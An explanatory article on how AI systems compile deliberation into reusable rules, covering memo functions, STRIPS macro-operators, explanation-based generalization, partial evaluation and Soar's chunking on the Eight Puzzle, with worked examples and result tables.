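# Compiling deliberation into learned rules: chunking, explanation-based learning and the utility problem

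## Deliberating and acting by rule

Some AI systems deliberate, which means they work through several steps of search or inference when they need an answer. Some of these systems then save the result as an if-then rule, so that they can solve a later problem of the same kind in one step. This is called a compiled rule, after the compiler, a program that translates source code once so that the computer need not interpret it on every run. Researchers have built systems that learn this way since around 1970 and have called the process chunking, explanation-based learning or knowledge compilation, depending on the system. Examples include Soar and ACT-R, two long-lived software architectures that model general intelligence; PRODIGY, a planning program of the 1980s; and many SAT solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Some language models have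 recently begun to store the results of their own reasoning too.

"Knowledge compilation" has a second meaning in the literature on logic, where it refers to translating a formula into an equivalent form that makes certain questions about it quick to answer. This separate technique starts from the formula rather than from a problem that a system has just solved.

### What search costs

Deliberation is usually described as a search through states. A state describes a situation, such as which room a robot is in and where the boxes are. An operator turns one state into another, but it applies only where its preconditions hold. For example, a robot can go through a door only from a room that has the door. The program starts from the initial state and tries operators until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. The sequence of operators that led there is its plan.

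Search is difficult because the number of possible paths grows quickly with their length. If three operators apply in every state (a branching factor of 3), there are 3 paths of one step, 9 of two steps, $3^{10}$ = 59,049 of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty steps. Practical programs try promising operators first and avoid returning to states they have already seen. This helps a great deal, but the number of paths still tends to grow exponentially with the length of the solution.

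Storing earlier solutions can reduce the number of steps in a search. Suppose a program has stored two sequences of five steps, can use each as a single operator, and meets a problem that the two together solve. It now chooses among five operators at each of two steps, which makes 25 paths. If it has instead stored one sequence that applies everywhere but never helps, it chooses among four operators at each of ten steps. That makes 1,048,576 paths, almost eighteen times as many as with nothing stored. Whether storing solutions reduces the search therefore depends on which ones the program stores and how often they help. Compiled rules turned out to have a similar difficulty, called the utility problem, in which checking whether the rules apply can take more time than they save.

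### Rules, working memory and matching

A production rule has conditions and actions. The conditions refer to working memory, which stores the facts and goals the system is currently using. When the conditions hold, the rule can fire and carry out its actions, which usually add something to working memory or remove something from it.

Laird (2022) gives an example with toy blocks in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*. One rule proposes moving a block to the table if the block sits on another block and has nothing on top of it. The rule uses a variable for the block, and in the match step the system finds the objects in working memory that can fill it. If three blocks meet the description, the rule matches in three ways and produces three proposals. A second rule can then reject any proposal to move a block that already belongs to the tower under construction. Many rule-based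 systems choose a single rule to fire at the end of each cycle. Soar instead fires all matching rules in parallel and uses a fixed procedure to choose between the proposed operators. If the rules do not settle that choice, Soar reaches an impasse and starts to deliberate.

Matching a rule takes time even when the rule turns out not to apply. In a world of ten objects, a rule with three variables can be filled in 1,000 ways. Good matching algorithms check far fewer than that, but they still do some work, so every rule a system keeps adds some match cost.

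Suppose a robot in a corridor has a parcel for the room next to it. If it searches, it tries sequences of moves in its model of the building until one delivers the parcel. With a suitable rule, it only has to check that it is holding a parcel, that it is in the corridor and that the door in front of it is the addressee's. It then goes in without comparing alternatives or predicting consequences. The rule's conditions need not include why going in is a good idea, because a person or earlier deliberation worked that out when the rule was made.

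### Memo functions

A simple way to store results is to write down each answer next to its question. Michie (1968), in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, proposed building this into programming languages. He pointed out that a mathematical function is distinct from both the procedure for computing it and a table of its values, so a computer can use whichever is more convenient at the time. Each function would have a "rule part", the procedure, and a "rote part", the table. Whenever the machine computed a value by rule, it would add an entry to the table, and the programmer would not have to think about which part had supplied an answer.

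Popplestone's (1998) summary of Michie's article, *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, reproduces Michie's example of the factorial. The procedure computes the factorial of *n* by multiplying *n* by the factorial of *n* − 1. One added line of code attaches a table with room for 100 entries. Because the procedure calls itself, computing the factorial of 5 also fills in the entries for the smaller numbers, and a later request for the factorial of 7 needs only two more multiplications. Michie's proposal went further than the memoisation programmers use today, because it also allowed for a rule part that would modify itself to agree better with the table.

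A memo table with a plain equality test is safe because it returns exactly what the procedure returned before, but it applies only to inputs it has already stored. An entry for 5 can help with 6 only if the procedure runs on 6 and uses the result for 5 along the way. A table of robot plans that worked this way would help only a robot that faced exactly the same rooms and boxes again.

### Plans with the constants taken out

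Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) dealt with this narrowness in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. Their planner, STRIPS, controlled a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms. They extended it to turn a finished plan into a macro-operator, a stored sequence of actions that the planner can use as a single action. In *Explanation-Based Learning*, a survey of the field, Ellman (1987) counts STRIPS among the first programs to do chunking, and traces the idea of combining operators into macros to Saul Amarel's 1968 paper on the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle.

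Their worked example has three rooms in a row. The robot is in room R1, a box is in R2, and door D1 connects the two. Door D2 leads on from R2 to R3. The goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS describes every operator by its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes, and it plans backwards from the goal. Pushing the box through D1 would put it in R1, but that requires the robot to be in the same room as the box. Going through D1 would bring the robot there. The plan is therefore:

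1. Go through D1 from R1 into R2.
2. Push the box through D1 from R2 into R1.

Fikes and colleagues rejected generalizing this plan by simply replacing each name with a variable, for two reasons. First, some names have to stay. If the robot had only a special push that works from R2 into R1, a plan with R2 replaced by "any room" would fail. Second, the replacement can leave the plan too narrow. R1 is both the room where the robot starts and the room where the box ends up, so replacing it with a single variable would force these to be the same room, which the plan doesn't require.

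Their procedure analyzes why the plan worked. During planning, STRIPS proves that the preconditions of each action hold and records the facts that each proof used. To generalize the plan, it first replaces every occurrence of a name in those facts with a separate variable, so the two occurrences of R1 become different variables. The result is too general, because it doesn't require the robot to enter the room where the box is. The program then repeats the original proofs step by step with the variables in place, and merges two variables wherever a proof works only if they stand for the same thing. The final plan is to go from any room into an adjacent one that contains a box, and to push that box into any room adjacent to it. If the robot is next in R3 with the box in R2 again, STRIPS can use the same macro-operator to take the robot through D2 and have it push the box through D1 into R1,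 even though it never solved that problem by search.

In an early case of overgeneralization, the procedure could produce plans that covered situations in which the original reasoning would not have held. For example, a plan might push one box to one place and a second box to another. In the plan's general form, both variables could refer to the same box, and the planner would then conclude that one box can be in two places at once. The proofs had not needed a condition that the boxes differ, because they were different in the original problem. To repair this, Fikes and colleagues had the program check which facts each action would delete if two variables coincided, and add the condition where it was needed.

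STRIPS can also use part of a stored plan. For each step, it records the facts the step needs and the facts it supplies to later steps, so it can drop steps that do not contribute to the present goal. In one example, this reduces a plan from seven steps to three. The same record helps during execution. When a box blocked the door the robot was about to use, the program found other values for the plan's variables and sent the robot through a fourth room.

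Fikes and colleagues then gave the system five problems in turn, in a modelled environment of seven rooms and eight doors. Times are in minutes and seconds and include the time spent making the macro-operator.

| Problem | Nodes searched, without macros | Nodes searched, with macros | Total time, without macros | Total time, with macros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3:05 | 3:05 |
| 2 | 33 | 9 | 9:42 | 3:54 |
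| 3 | 22 | 14 | 7:03 | 6:34 |
| 4 | 51 | 9 | 14:09 | 4:37 |
| 5 | not solved | 14 | not solved | 9:13 |

The fifth problem took eleven actions, and STRIPS could not solve it without macros. The series somewhat overstates the benefit of macros, since its designers chose problems that show the different ways a new plan can reuse an old one. The third problem is perhaps the most instructive, because macros shrank the search by more than a third but hardly changed the total time. Excluding the time taken to make the macro, the planner spent about 16 seconds on each node without macros and about 23 with them, probably because it had more stored material to test at every step.

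Fikes and colleagues anticipated this kind of trouble. They warned that a long macro-operator can have so many preconditions that the program is unlikely to prove them all, and that a system that learns plans must forget some or risk being swamped by them. STRIPS deleted any macro that a newer one fully contained, and only two were left after the five problems. Fikes and colleagues also suggested discarding macros that the planner seldom used, but they did not try it.

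### From stored plans to rules

A macro-operator shortens the search but does not end it, since the planner still has to choose which macro to use and where. A further step is to turn the stored plan into rules that select the action directly. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) do this with a planner called MOOSE in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, and cite the 1972 paper as one origin of their method.

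They work backwards through a finished plan by goal regression, which computes what must be true before an action so that the goal holds after it. For a goal $g$ and an action $a$ that achieves part of $g$ and destroys none of it,

$$\mathrm{regr}(g,a) = (g \setminus \mathrm{add}(a)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a).$$

Regressing a goal through an action means removing what the action adds and putting in what the action requires. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring a cake from the backyard to the kitchen, where there is also a dog. The last action of the plan is to put the cake down. Regressing the goal through it gives two facts, that the robot is in the kitchen and that it holds the cake. The dog is left out because no action depended on it. Replacing the names with variables gives the rule that if the goal is to have an object at a place, and the robot is at that place and holds the object,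 it puts the object down. Regressing through one more action gives a rule for when the robot holds the object somewhere else. That rule has two actions, moving to the goal location and putting the object down. The four-step plan yields four rules. On a new problem, MOOSE looks for a matching rule, starting with those closest to the goal, carries out its actions and repeats. It treats the state as a database and a rule's conditions as a query, so matching is a database lookup.

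MOOSE replaces every occurrence of a name with the same variable, the simple method that Fikes and colleagues had rejected. This makes the fourth rule too narrow. The robot started in the kitchen, where the cake was to go, so the rule applies only to a robot that starts at the destination. Another training problem with a different starting point will produce the more general rule. Chen and colleagues can accept this limitation because they learn from a set of problems rather than a single plan. On domains where a plan is easy to find but an optimal one is hard, MOOSE outperformed the leading planners by large margins. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) applies the same combination of regression and variables to demonstrations.

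### Faster answers and new knowledge

It is debatable whether a system that stores such results has learned anything. STRIPS had the descriptions of all its operators from the start, and every macro-operator follows from them.

Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed describing a computer system by its knowledge and goals, without regard to its data structures. An observer ascribes to the system whatever knowledge and goals make its behaviour rational, and predicts that it will choose actions that it knows will lead to its goals. Newell did not discuss learning, but Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, extended the idea to it, assuming that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. On this assumption, anyone who has heard the rules of chess knows how to play perfectly, because the best move in each position follows from the rules. Practice then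 adds no knowledge and only makes some of the consequences available in time to be useful.

Dietterich calls it symbol-level learning when a system performs better but the description of its knowledge stays the same. His example is LEX, a program that solved integrals and learned which technique to try on which kind of expression. Given unlimited time, LEX could have solved every solvable integral without learning anything. By contrast, a program given only the facts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man cannot infer whether Homer is mortal, however long it computes. Adding the fact that Homer is a man gives the program new knowledge, and it can then infer that he is mortal. Programs that generalize from examples can also reach conclusions that their inputs don't imply. After seeing one small red square labelled "pretty" and one large black square labelled "ugly", such a program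 may conclude that all red things are pretty.

Treating a chess beginner as already knowing perfect play is odd, and Dietterich himself found the result unsatisfying for grandmasters, who spend years learning. He suggested dividing the player into a part that knows the rules, which learns nothing, and a store of recognized board positions, which gains knowledge. STRIPS shows the same oddity on a small scale. By Dietterich's definition it knew the eleven-step plan for the fifth problem all along, but it could not find that plan without macros, so a gain in speed can decide whether a system solves a problem at all.

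Most compiled rules belong to symbol-level learning. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a later version of his analysis, Dietterich describes chunking in Soar as a kind of generalized caching that, by itself, only speeds up what the system would have computed anyway. But if Soar takes in facts from outside and reasons about them in a suitable way, chunking can store those facts as well. Another exception is LEAP, a program that learned steps in chip design by explaining examples. LEAP could already have derived each step it learned as a legal one, but it preferred the learned steps to other legal ones, on the assumption that its examples were good designs and not merely legal ones. That preference did not follow from what it had known before.

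The distinction also gives a way to judge a compiled rule. Dietterich describes symbol-level learning as "correctness-preserving program improvement", and the system's original knowledge is the standard of correctness. Whenever it fires, a rule that only saves time must give an answer that the deliberation could have given.

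## Learning a general rule from one explained example

STRIPS could generalize a plan after solving a single problem because it recorded why the plan worked. In the early 1980s, several research groups built programs that did the same with other kinds of reasoning. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) set out a common method for them. Most learning programs of the time looked for what many examples of a concept had in common, but could not justify the generalizations they made. In explanation-based generalization, a program uses what it already knows to prove that one example belongs to the concept, then keeps only the features the proof needed.

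Ellman illustrates the idea with the card game hearts, in which players try not to win tricks that contain hearts. A student watches a teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts. Another player leads the eight of hearts, and the teacher plays the seven. The student reasons that the teacher wants to lose this trick but also to get rid of high cards, and that the seven is the highest heart sure to lose. This explanation does not depend on the score or the number of tricks played, so the student can adopt a general rule to play the highest legal card that is sure to lose whenever a trick contains hearts. If a later trick contains a heart but the leading card is the ten of spades, a student with the ace, eight and four of spades will play the eight.

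### Inputs and steps

The method takes four inputs:

- The goal concept is a definition of what the program should learn to recognize, in terms that it cannot yet test directly.
- The training example is one case that fits the goal concept.
- The domain theory contains the facts and rules from which the program can prove that the example fits.
- The operationality criterion specifies which terms the learned rule may use. A description is operational if the program can test it directly and cheaply.

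Without the criterion, the definition of the goal concept would already be a correct answer and the program would have nothing to learn. In *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, Rosenbloom and Laird (1986) showed how this scheme corresponds to learning in Soar, which sets its own learning tasks as it solves problems.

The program first proves that the example satisfies the goal concept, continuing each branch of the proof until it reaches operational terms. It then regresses the goal concept through the proof to find general conditions under which the same proof would succeed. This is much like the way MOOSE regresses a goal through a plan, but with rules of inference in place of actions. At each step, the program replaces a conclusion with the conditions of the rule that established it.

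### A box on an end table

Mitchell and colleagues work through an example in which a program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. In words, the goal concept and the theory are:

1. It is safe to stack *x* on *y* if *y* is not fragile or *x* is lighter than *y*.
2. *x* is lighter than *y* if the weight of *x* is less than the weight of *y*.
3. The weight of an object is its volume times its density.
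4. The weight of an end table is 5, by default.

The training example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, and the two objects have different owners. The operational terms are those that describe examples, such as volume, density and colour, and a few easily computed tests such as "less than".

The proof starts from the box's volume and density, which give it a weight of 0.1 by the third rule. By the fourth rule, the end table weighs 5. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table, so it is safe to stack it there. Regressing the goal through this proof gives:

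$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{SAFE-TO-STACK}(x,y)\\
\Leftarrow\;&\text{LIGHTER}(x,y)\\
\Leftarrow\;&\text{WEIGHT}(x,w_1)\wedge\text{WEIGHT}(y,w_2)\wedge w_1<w_2\\
\Leftarrow\;&\text{VOLUME}(x,v)\wedge\text{DENSITY}(x,d)\wedge\text{ISA}(y,\text{ENDTABLE})\wedge v\cdot d<5
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line contains the conditions of the learned rule. An object of volume 20 and density 0.2 weighs 4, so it passes the test. At a density of 0.3, it would weigh 6 and fail.

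The rule omits the colours and owners, and does not require *x* to be a box, because no step of the proof used those facts. The numbers 1 and 0.1 become variables because the third rule works for any volume and density. The number 5 stays because it comes from the theory, and *y* must be an end table because the fourth rule applies only to end tables. Fragility does not appear because the proof used the other alternative in the goal concept. Simply replacing names and numbers with variables would not have produced this rule, because the product of volume and density appears nowhere in the example. A program that looked for shared features would have had to consider a huge number of simpler combinations before reaching this one.

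The goal concept can also describe a good decision in a search. Mitchell and colleagues take an example from LEX, a program that learned which technique to try on an integral. The goal concept is the class of integrals for which it helps to move a constant outside the integral sign, and the example is $\int 7x^2\,dx$. Moving the 7 outside leaves $\int x^2\,dx$, which the power rule solves. The power rule works for every exponent except −1, so the program learns to make the move for any constant times a power of *x* other than $x^{-1}$. The move also helps with $\int 7x^{-1}\,dx$, but a different rule solves the remaining integral, so the program would need another example to learn that case.

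In both cases the learned conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Full regression would consider every way a rule could establish its conclusion, while Mitchell and colleagues follow only the alternatives that the example's proof used. Zito-Wolf (1991), reviewing Steven Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, reports that Minton proved his version of the method finds the most general correct rule that keeps the structure of the example's proof.

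### DeJong and Mooney's alternative

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning: An Alternative View*, pointed out that the second step, regression, generalizes the conditions of the rule but leaves its conclusion as general as the original goal, even if the proof supports less. In their example, a program explains a suicide. Its theory includes the rules that a person who hates someone and has a weapon kills them, and that a depressed person hates themselves. Regression starts from "*x* kills *y*" and ends with the conditions that *y* is depressed and has bought a gun. Nothing in these conditions connects *x* to *y*, so the rule would conclude that everyone kills *y*. The rule is over-general, like the STRIPS plans that could put one box in two places at once. The program can correct it by running the proof again from the general conditions and storing only what that proof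 establishes.

DeJong and Mooney avoid the second run by keeping two lists of variable values, one specific and one general, while the program builds the proof. When a condition matches a fact of the example, such as the box's volume of 1, the program records the match only in the specific list. When a condition matches the conclusion of another rule, it records the match in both. Applying the general list to the proof then gives the general rule, including its correct conclusion. Krawchuk and Witten (1988) also built generalization into the problem solver, so it happens during inference rather than as a separate step.

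A larger disagreement concerned how far to generalize. Suppose the theory gives an ashtray a default weight of 1 and the program does not know its density. The program can still use the theory to prove that the ashtray is safe on an end table, but it can't use the learned rule, which requires a volume and a density. DeJong and Mooney found this especially troublesome in their own program, GENESIS, which learned from stories. In one story John forces Mary into his car at gunpoint, locks her in his hotel room and telephones her father, who pays $250,000 for her release. The telephone call is part of the explanation, because the father has to learn about the bargain, so a rule that kept the whole proof would cover only kidnappings in which the kidnapper uses a telephone.

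GENESIS already had general schemas, or stored patterns of action, for capturing a person, communicating and bargaining. It removed the details that these schemas could supply again, including the gun, the car and the telephone, and generalized the rest. The father became anyone with a close relationship to the captive. The same approach can improve on an inefficient demonstration. If an expert moves a robot arm in three steps where a single, more efficient movement would do, the program can put that movement into the explanation before generalizing.

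Cutting the proof short makes the rule more general but leaves more work for later. If the stacking proof stops at the two weights, the rule also covers the ashtray, but the program has to work out both weights each time it uses the rule. Zito-Wolf observes that there is little evidence that expanding every condition into the most basic terms is best.

### What counts as operational

Mitchell and colleagues specify the operational terms in advance as a list of predicates, which are properties or relations such as VOLUME or LESS. DeJong and Mooney objected that how hard a test is depends on what the program applies it to. Their example is PROVABLE, which is easy to test for "2 + 2 = 4", but no program could test it for Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then still unproved. Volume is likewise easy to find for a box but may be hard to find for an irregular solid. Allowing only predicates that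 are easy to test in every case would rule out volume and density, and therefore the stacking rule, which uses them.

The set of operational terms can also change as the system learns. DeJong and Mooney consider a goal operational if the system has a schema that can achieve it, so each new schema makes further goals operational. They would therefore derive the criterion from the problem solver rather than supply it as an input.

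A list of permitted terms also cannot show whether a rule will save more time than it takes to check. Mitchell and colleagues describe METALEX, a program by Richard Keller that ran the integral solver with different versions of a rule and measured the solver's performance. METALEX could accept a rule that was only approximately correct if it improved performance enough. Minton later replaced the criterion with a measure of how much time a rule saves on average. Zito-Wolf thought this made the idea easier to test but lost part of its original meaning, because researchers had also wanted rules to be concise and suitably general.

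### Partial evaluation and the role of the example

Explanation-based generalization closely resembles partial evaluation, a way of speeding up programs. A partial evaluator takes a program and part of its input, carries out the steps that part allows, and produces a specialized program to handle the remaining input. A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules, so a domain theory can be run as one. Zito-Wolf credits Kedar-Cabelli and McCarty (1987) and van Harmelen and Bundy (1988) with making the equivalence precise. In a logic program, both methods replace a goal with the conditions of the rules that define it, and stop at operational terms.

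A partial evaluator can derive rules from the stacking theory without an example. If we ignore fragility, it replaces "lighter" with a comparison of two weights. Each weight can come from the third rule or the fourth, which makes four combinations. One of them requires 5 to be less than 5, so the evaluator can discard it. The other three become rules, including the one the program learned from the box and the end table.

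If the theory had ten ways to find each of the two weights, there would be a hundred combinations. A recursive definition, which refers to itself, could keep the evaluator running forever. *On the Efficiency of Meta-level Inference* (van Harmelen, 1989) lists a lack of information before the program runs among the main problems of partial evaluation. An example helps because its proof is finite and follows one alternative at each step. *Explanation Based Program Transformation* (Bruynooghe, De Raedt and De Schreye, 1989) describes this as using the example to control the partial evaluation. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about a program that learns to recognize cups. If it worked only from a cup's function, it would in effect have to design every possible cup, including many it would never encounter.

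The theory alone therefore justifies the rule. The example only affects which of the theory's many consequences the program stores.

The learned rule covers only part of the goal concept, so the program has to keep the original theory for everything else. In *Lazy Partial Evaluation*, Clark and Holte (1992) proposed a hybrid of explanation-based generalization and partial evaluation that also generalizes and stores the work done on failed proofs. Together, the stored proofs are equivalent to the original definition and can replace it. The hybrid needs less computation than explanation-based generalization and avoids the very large amount of memory that partial evaluation can require.

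A rule can also inherit inefficiencies from the proof. For example, each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so a program that follows this definition to compute the fifth number computes the third one twice. Bruynooghe and colleagues use the proof of one example to find such repetitions, then rewrite the program to avoid them for every input, which changes the structure of the proof.

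### Imperfect theories

The learned rule is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Mitchell and colleagues note that their stacking theory is inconsistent, because it can give an end table two different weights. If a table has volume 10 and density 0.3, it weighs 3 by the third rule and 5 by the fourth. The learned rule tests only whether the object is an end table, so it would allow a box that weighs 4 to be stacked on this table. The theory can justify this using the fourth rule, but the box is heavier than the table.

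A theory can also be too simple. The theory in the cup example defines a cup as an open vessel that is stable and can be lifted, and it treats anything light with a handle as liftable. DeJong and Mooney describe a small pail whose handle arches over the opening. The pail meets this definition, but a hand on the handle gets in the way of drinking. Adding the condition that one can drink from a cup doesn't fix this, because the program may prove separately that the pail can be lifted and that one can drink from it. Checking all such interactions in advance would take far too long. DeJong and Mooney suggest keeping the simple theory and correcting the rule when it fails, using the earlier proof to find the step that caused the failure. They knew of no program that did this.

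In many domains the theory is incomplete, so the program cannot prove anything about the example at all. Economics cannot prove why a particular share doubled in price over a year. It can still suggest that the company's cash reserves may matter and that its president's middle initial probably does not. Mitchell and colleagues discuss three ways to combine such partial knowledge with induction from several examples:

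- Michael Lebowitz's program UNIMEM looked for patterns in the voting records of members of Congress, for example that Midwestern members support farm subsidies, and then tried to explain them.
- A program can instead generalize each example by explanation and then look for what the results have in common. This needs fewer examples than induction alone, but the final step is still a guess.
- Smadar Kedar-Cabelli proposed merging the explanations themselves. If one cup is easy to grasp because of its handle and another because it is conical, the merged rule accepts either.

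The third approach keeps a justification for the whole rule but requires a theory that can explain each example. The first can start from patterns that nobody has explained yet, which makes it better suited to a domain such as the stock market. Every learning program needs some basis for preferring one generalization to another. Ellman points out that an explicit theory, even an imperfect one, has the advantage that experts can examine it before the program has seen any examples.

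### Chess and negation

The rules of chess are complete and correct, but working out the consequences of most moves from them takes too long. Negation adds another difficulty. Leaving draws aside, a player can win from a position if some legal move leads to a position from which the opponent cannot win. Proving this negative condition requires a program to show that no reply lets the opponent win. A rule learned from one position must also account for replies that are available only in other positions.

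Schrödl notes in *Explanation-Based Generalization in Game Playing* that the standard method does not allow negation in the theory. Earlier game-playing programs got around this in different ways. One by Minton handled only positions in which a player could keep making two threats at once. Another, by Prasad Tadepalli, considered a single line of play and corrected its rules after they led to a mistake. Schrödl extended the proofs to include why alternatives fail, so that a learned rule covers all the opponent's replies.

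He tested this on endgames with a king and rook against a king and knight. The first training example was a position that White could win within three plies (a ply is a move by one player). The rules learned from it recognized 186 of 1,000 random positions of the same kind, and the rules learned from six examples recognized 90%. The learned rules never mistook another position for a win. Trying the rules from the first example took 3.9% of the time that the original program needed for the same 1,000 positions, and each further example added a little under one percentage point. When the rules do not recognize a position, the program must still search with the original theory, in addition to the time it spent trying the rules.

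## Chunking in Soar, worked through on the Eight Puzzle

Soar learns whenever an impasse has made it deliberate, and stores the answer as a rule called a chunk. It does not need a person to choose a goal concept or supply an example. In *Chunking in Soar*, published in *Machine Learning* in 1986, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) set out the procedure and followed one chunk from start to finish. They used the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a frame of nine cells. They wanted to find out whether this one procedure could do all the learning that an intelligent system needs.

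### Decisions and impasses

Soar treats every task as a search in a problem space, which is a set of states and operators. For each goal, the 1985 version chooses which problem space to use, which state to work from and which operator to apply.

Each choice takes one decision cycle. In the first phase, all the rules that match working memory fire in parallel. Their additions may cause more rules to match, so the phase lasts until no more rules can fire. Some rules add preferences, which rate the possible choices. In the second phase, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to make the choice. An "acceptable" preference makes an operator a candidate, and a "reject" preference removes it. "Better", "worse" and "equal" compare two candidates, while "best", "worst" and "indifferent" rate one candidate on its own. If two moves are acceptable, one preference that the first is better than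 the second is enough to decide between them.

If the preferences do not determine a choice, Soar reaches an impasse. There are four kinds:

- In a tie, there are several candidates and nothing to choose between them.
- In a conflict, two candidates are each rated better than the other.
- In a no-change impasse, the rules stop firing without suggesting any change. This often means that Soar has selected an operator but has no rule that carries it out.
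- In a rejection, the preferences rule out every candidate, including the current one.

Soar responds to all four kinds of impasse by opening a substate, a separate context with its own problem space, state and operator. It makes choices there with the same rules and decision procedure as before, so it can search, plan or do anything else it can do elsewhere. If it reaches another impasse, it opens a further substate below the first. Once the reasoning produces what was missing, Soar makes the interrupted decision and discards the substate and everything beneath it. Soar has kept this scheme, although the version Laird describes in 2022 makes decisions only about operators.

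### From an impasse to a chunk

Take the following start and goal:

$$
\text{Start}\quad
\begin{array}{|c|c|c|}
\hline 2&3&1\\
\hline \phantom{0}&8&4\\
\hline 7&6&5\\
\hline
\end{array}
\qquad\qquad
\text{Goal}\quad
\begin{array}{|c|c|c|}
\hline 1&2&3\\
\hline 8&\phantom{0}&4\\
\hline 7&6&5\\
\hline
\end{array}
$$

A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty cell, or blank. Solving the puzzle one tile at a time is hard because placing tile 3 can require moving tile 2 out of the way. Laird and colleagues therefore gave Soar a second problem space with larger operators. The first, place-blank, brings the blank to its final cell. The next, place-1, puts tile 1 in place and leaves the blank in its final cell. Each later operator places one more tile and restores any earlier ones it has disturbed.

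Soar begins as follows:

1. It selects place-blank. No rule carries out this operator, so Soar reaches a no-change impasse and opens a substate in which it can search through ordinary moves.
2. Three moves are possible: tile 8 can go left, tile 2 down or tile 7 up. No preference separates them, so there is a tie. Soar opens a second substate, whose operators evaluate the candidates.
3. It selects the operator that evaluates "left". No rule supplies an evaluation, so there is another no-change impasse and a third substate.
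4. In this substate, Soar applies "left" to its model of the board. The result has the blank in the centre, as place-blank requires, so Soar marks the evaluation of "left" as a success.
5. The success produces a preference for "left". The tie is over, and Soar discards the second and third substates. It makes the move, which completes place-blank, and goes on to place-1.

The third substate produced a result, so Soar builds a chunk from it. For the chunk's conditions, Soar lists the working-memory elements that its rules tested during the substate and that existed before the substate opened. Here the list includes the move under evaluation, the cells that held tile 8 and the blank, and the cell where the goal requires the blank to be. The new board is not on the list because Soar created it inside the substate.

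The chunk's actions are the results of the substate, meaning anything the reasoning attached to an object that existed beforehand. Here the result is the mark of success on the evaluation. The new board is not a result because nothing outside the substate refers to it. The chunk now marks the evaluation as a success if Soar is evaluating a move, the move brings the blank to its required cell, and every tile that has to be in place is in place.

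At this stage the chunk still refers to particular objects by identifiers such as S1 or O2, which Soar generates as it runs. A rule that contained them would never match again, so Soar replaces them with variables. Every occurrence of an identifier becomes the same variable, and different identifiers become variables that must match different objects. Constants, such as attribute names, stay as they are.

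The resulting chunk can be too narrow, because if one object happened to fill two roles, a single object must fill both again for the chunk to apply. The simple replacement that Fikes and colleagues rejected for STRIPS had the same problem. Laird and colleagues accepted the narrowness because it only means that Soar may have to learn another chunk. Requiring different variables to match different objects also prevents the STRIPS error of letting two variables refer to the same box.

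The chunk gets most of its generality from leaving out features that the reasoning never tested. The evaluation of "left" didn't depend on the number on the moving tile, so the chunk applies to any tile. Replacing identifiers with variables only lets the chunk match the same situation when it recurs.

The chunks therefore depend heavily on how the designer represents the board. Richard Korf, whose work on the puzzle Laird and colleagues were following, had stored the board as a list of positions, with tile 1's position first, tile 2's second, and so on. A program that uses such a list needs a tile's number to look up its position, so its chunks would contain that number. Soar's version represents cells and tiles as separate objects, links each cell to its neighbours, and uses further objects to record which tile is in which cell. Soar can then test whether two cells are adjacent without testing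 where they are on the board.

Chunks can also be narrower than necessary because the 1985 procedure collects everything Soar tested while reasoning, including on paths that failed. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987), in *Varieties of Learning in Soar*, describe a later procedure that starts from the result and traces back through the rules that produced it. A chunk can be over-general too, for example when Soar stopped reasoning because it had nothing left to try.

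### Making the chunk cheaper to match

Soar then rewrites the chunk to reduce its match cost. It first removes conditions that hardly restrict the match, such as one that only requires an object to have a value.

The second change deals with copying. Suppose Soar had worked out in a substate how to make a move, and the chunk had to build the new board. The chunk would need seven conditions to copy the positions of the seven tiles that don't move. Each condition could match any of the seven, giving 7! = 5,040 ways to match the rule, all with the same effect. Soar avoids this by splitting the chunk into one rule that creates what is new and another that has a single copying condition and fires seven times.

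Finally, Soar reorders the conditions, because their order affects the speed of its matching algorithm. Laird and colleagues found that reordering sometimes made execution more than ten times faster.

### Learning to solve every position

Korf had shown that a small table of macro-operators can solve the Eight Puzzle from any of its 181,440 solvable positions. For each tile and each cell where it might be, the table contains a sequence of moves that puts the tile in place and restores the ones already placed. The blank can start in eight wrong cells. Once it is in place, tile 1 can be in seven wrong cells, then tile 2 in six, and so on down to two for tile 6. The last two tiles must then be in place too, because no solvable position has only those two swapped. The table therefore needs 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35 macro-operators.

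Laird and colleagues tested whether Soar could learn the equivalent of this table by chunking. STRIPS stored each macro-operator as one structure, but Soar learned a set of chunks that each make it prefer or reject a move in a particular situation. Together, these chunks let Soar make the sequence of moves without an impasse. Soar could also have learned chunks that carry out a whole operator, such as place-5, in one step. They switched this off because such a chunk would put the tile in place in Soar's model without making the moves on a real puzzle.

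Soar was too slow to find all the sequences by search, so at each tie a person indicated which move it should evaluate first. Soar still followed the move until it succeeded or failed, and it built its chunks from this evaluation. The experiment therefore tested how well Soar generalizes a solution, but not whether it can find all the solutions by itself.

Soar needed 61 chunks for the full table. To see where the savings came from, Laird and colleagues worked out by hand how many chunks it would have needed with less transfer between the macro-operators.

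| Transfer between macro-operators | Chunks needed |
|---|---|
| None | 230 |
| None, with a rule against undoing the last move | 170 |
| Sequences for the same tile share their final moves | 112 |
| Sequences for the same tile also share rotated and reflected patterns | 83 |
| Sequences for different tiles also share patterns | 61 |

Solutions share endings when, for example, a blank in a corner reaches the centre through an edge cell, because the chunk for a blank that starts in that edge cell can then apply. Transfer to rotated and reflected positions depends on the representation. Soar had not been given a description of the puzzle's symmetry, but chunks that test only which cells are adjacent work equally well on any side of the board.

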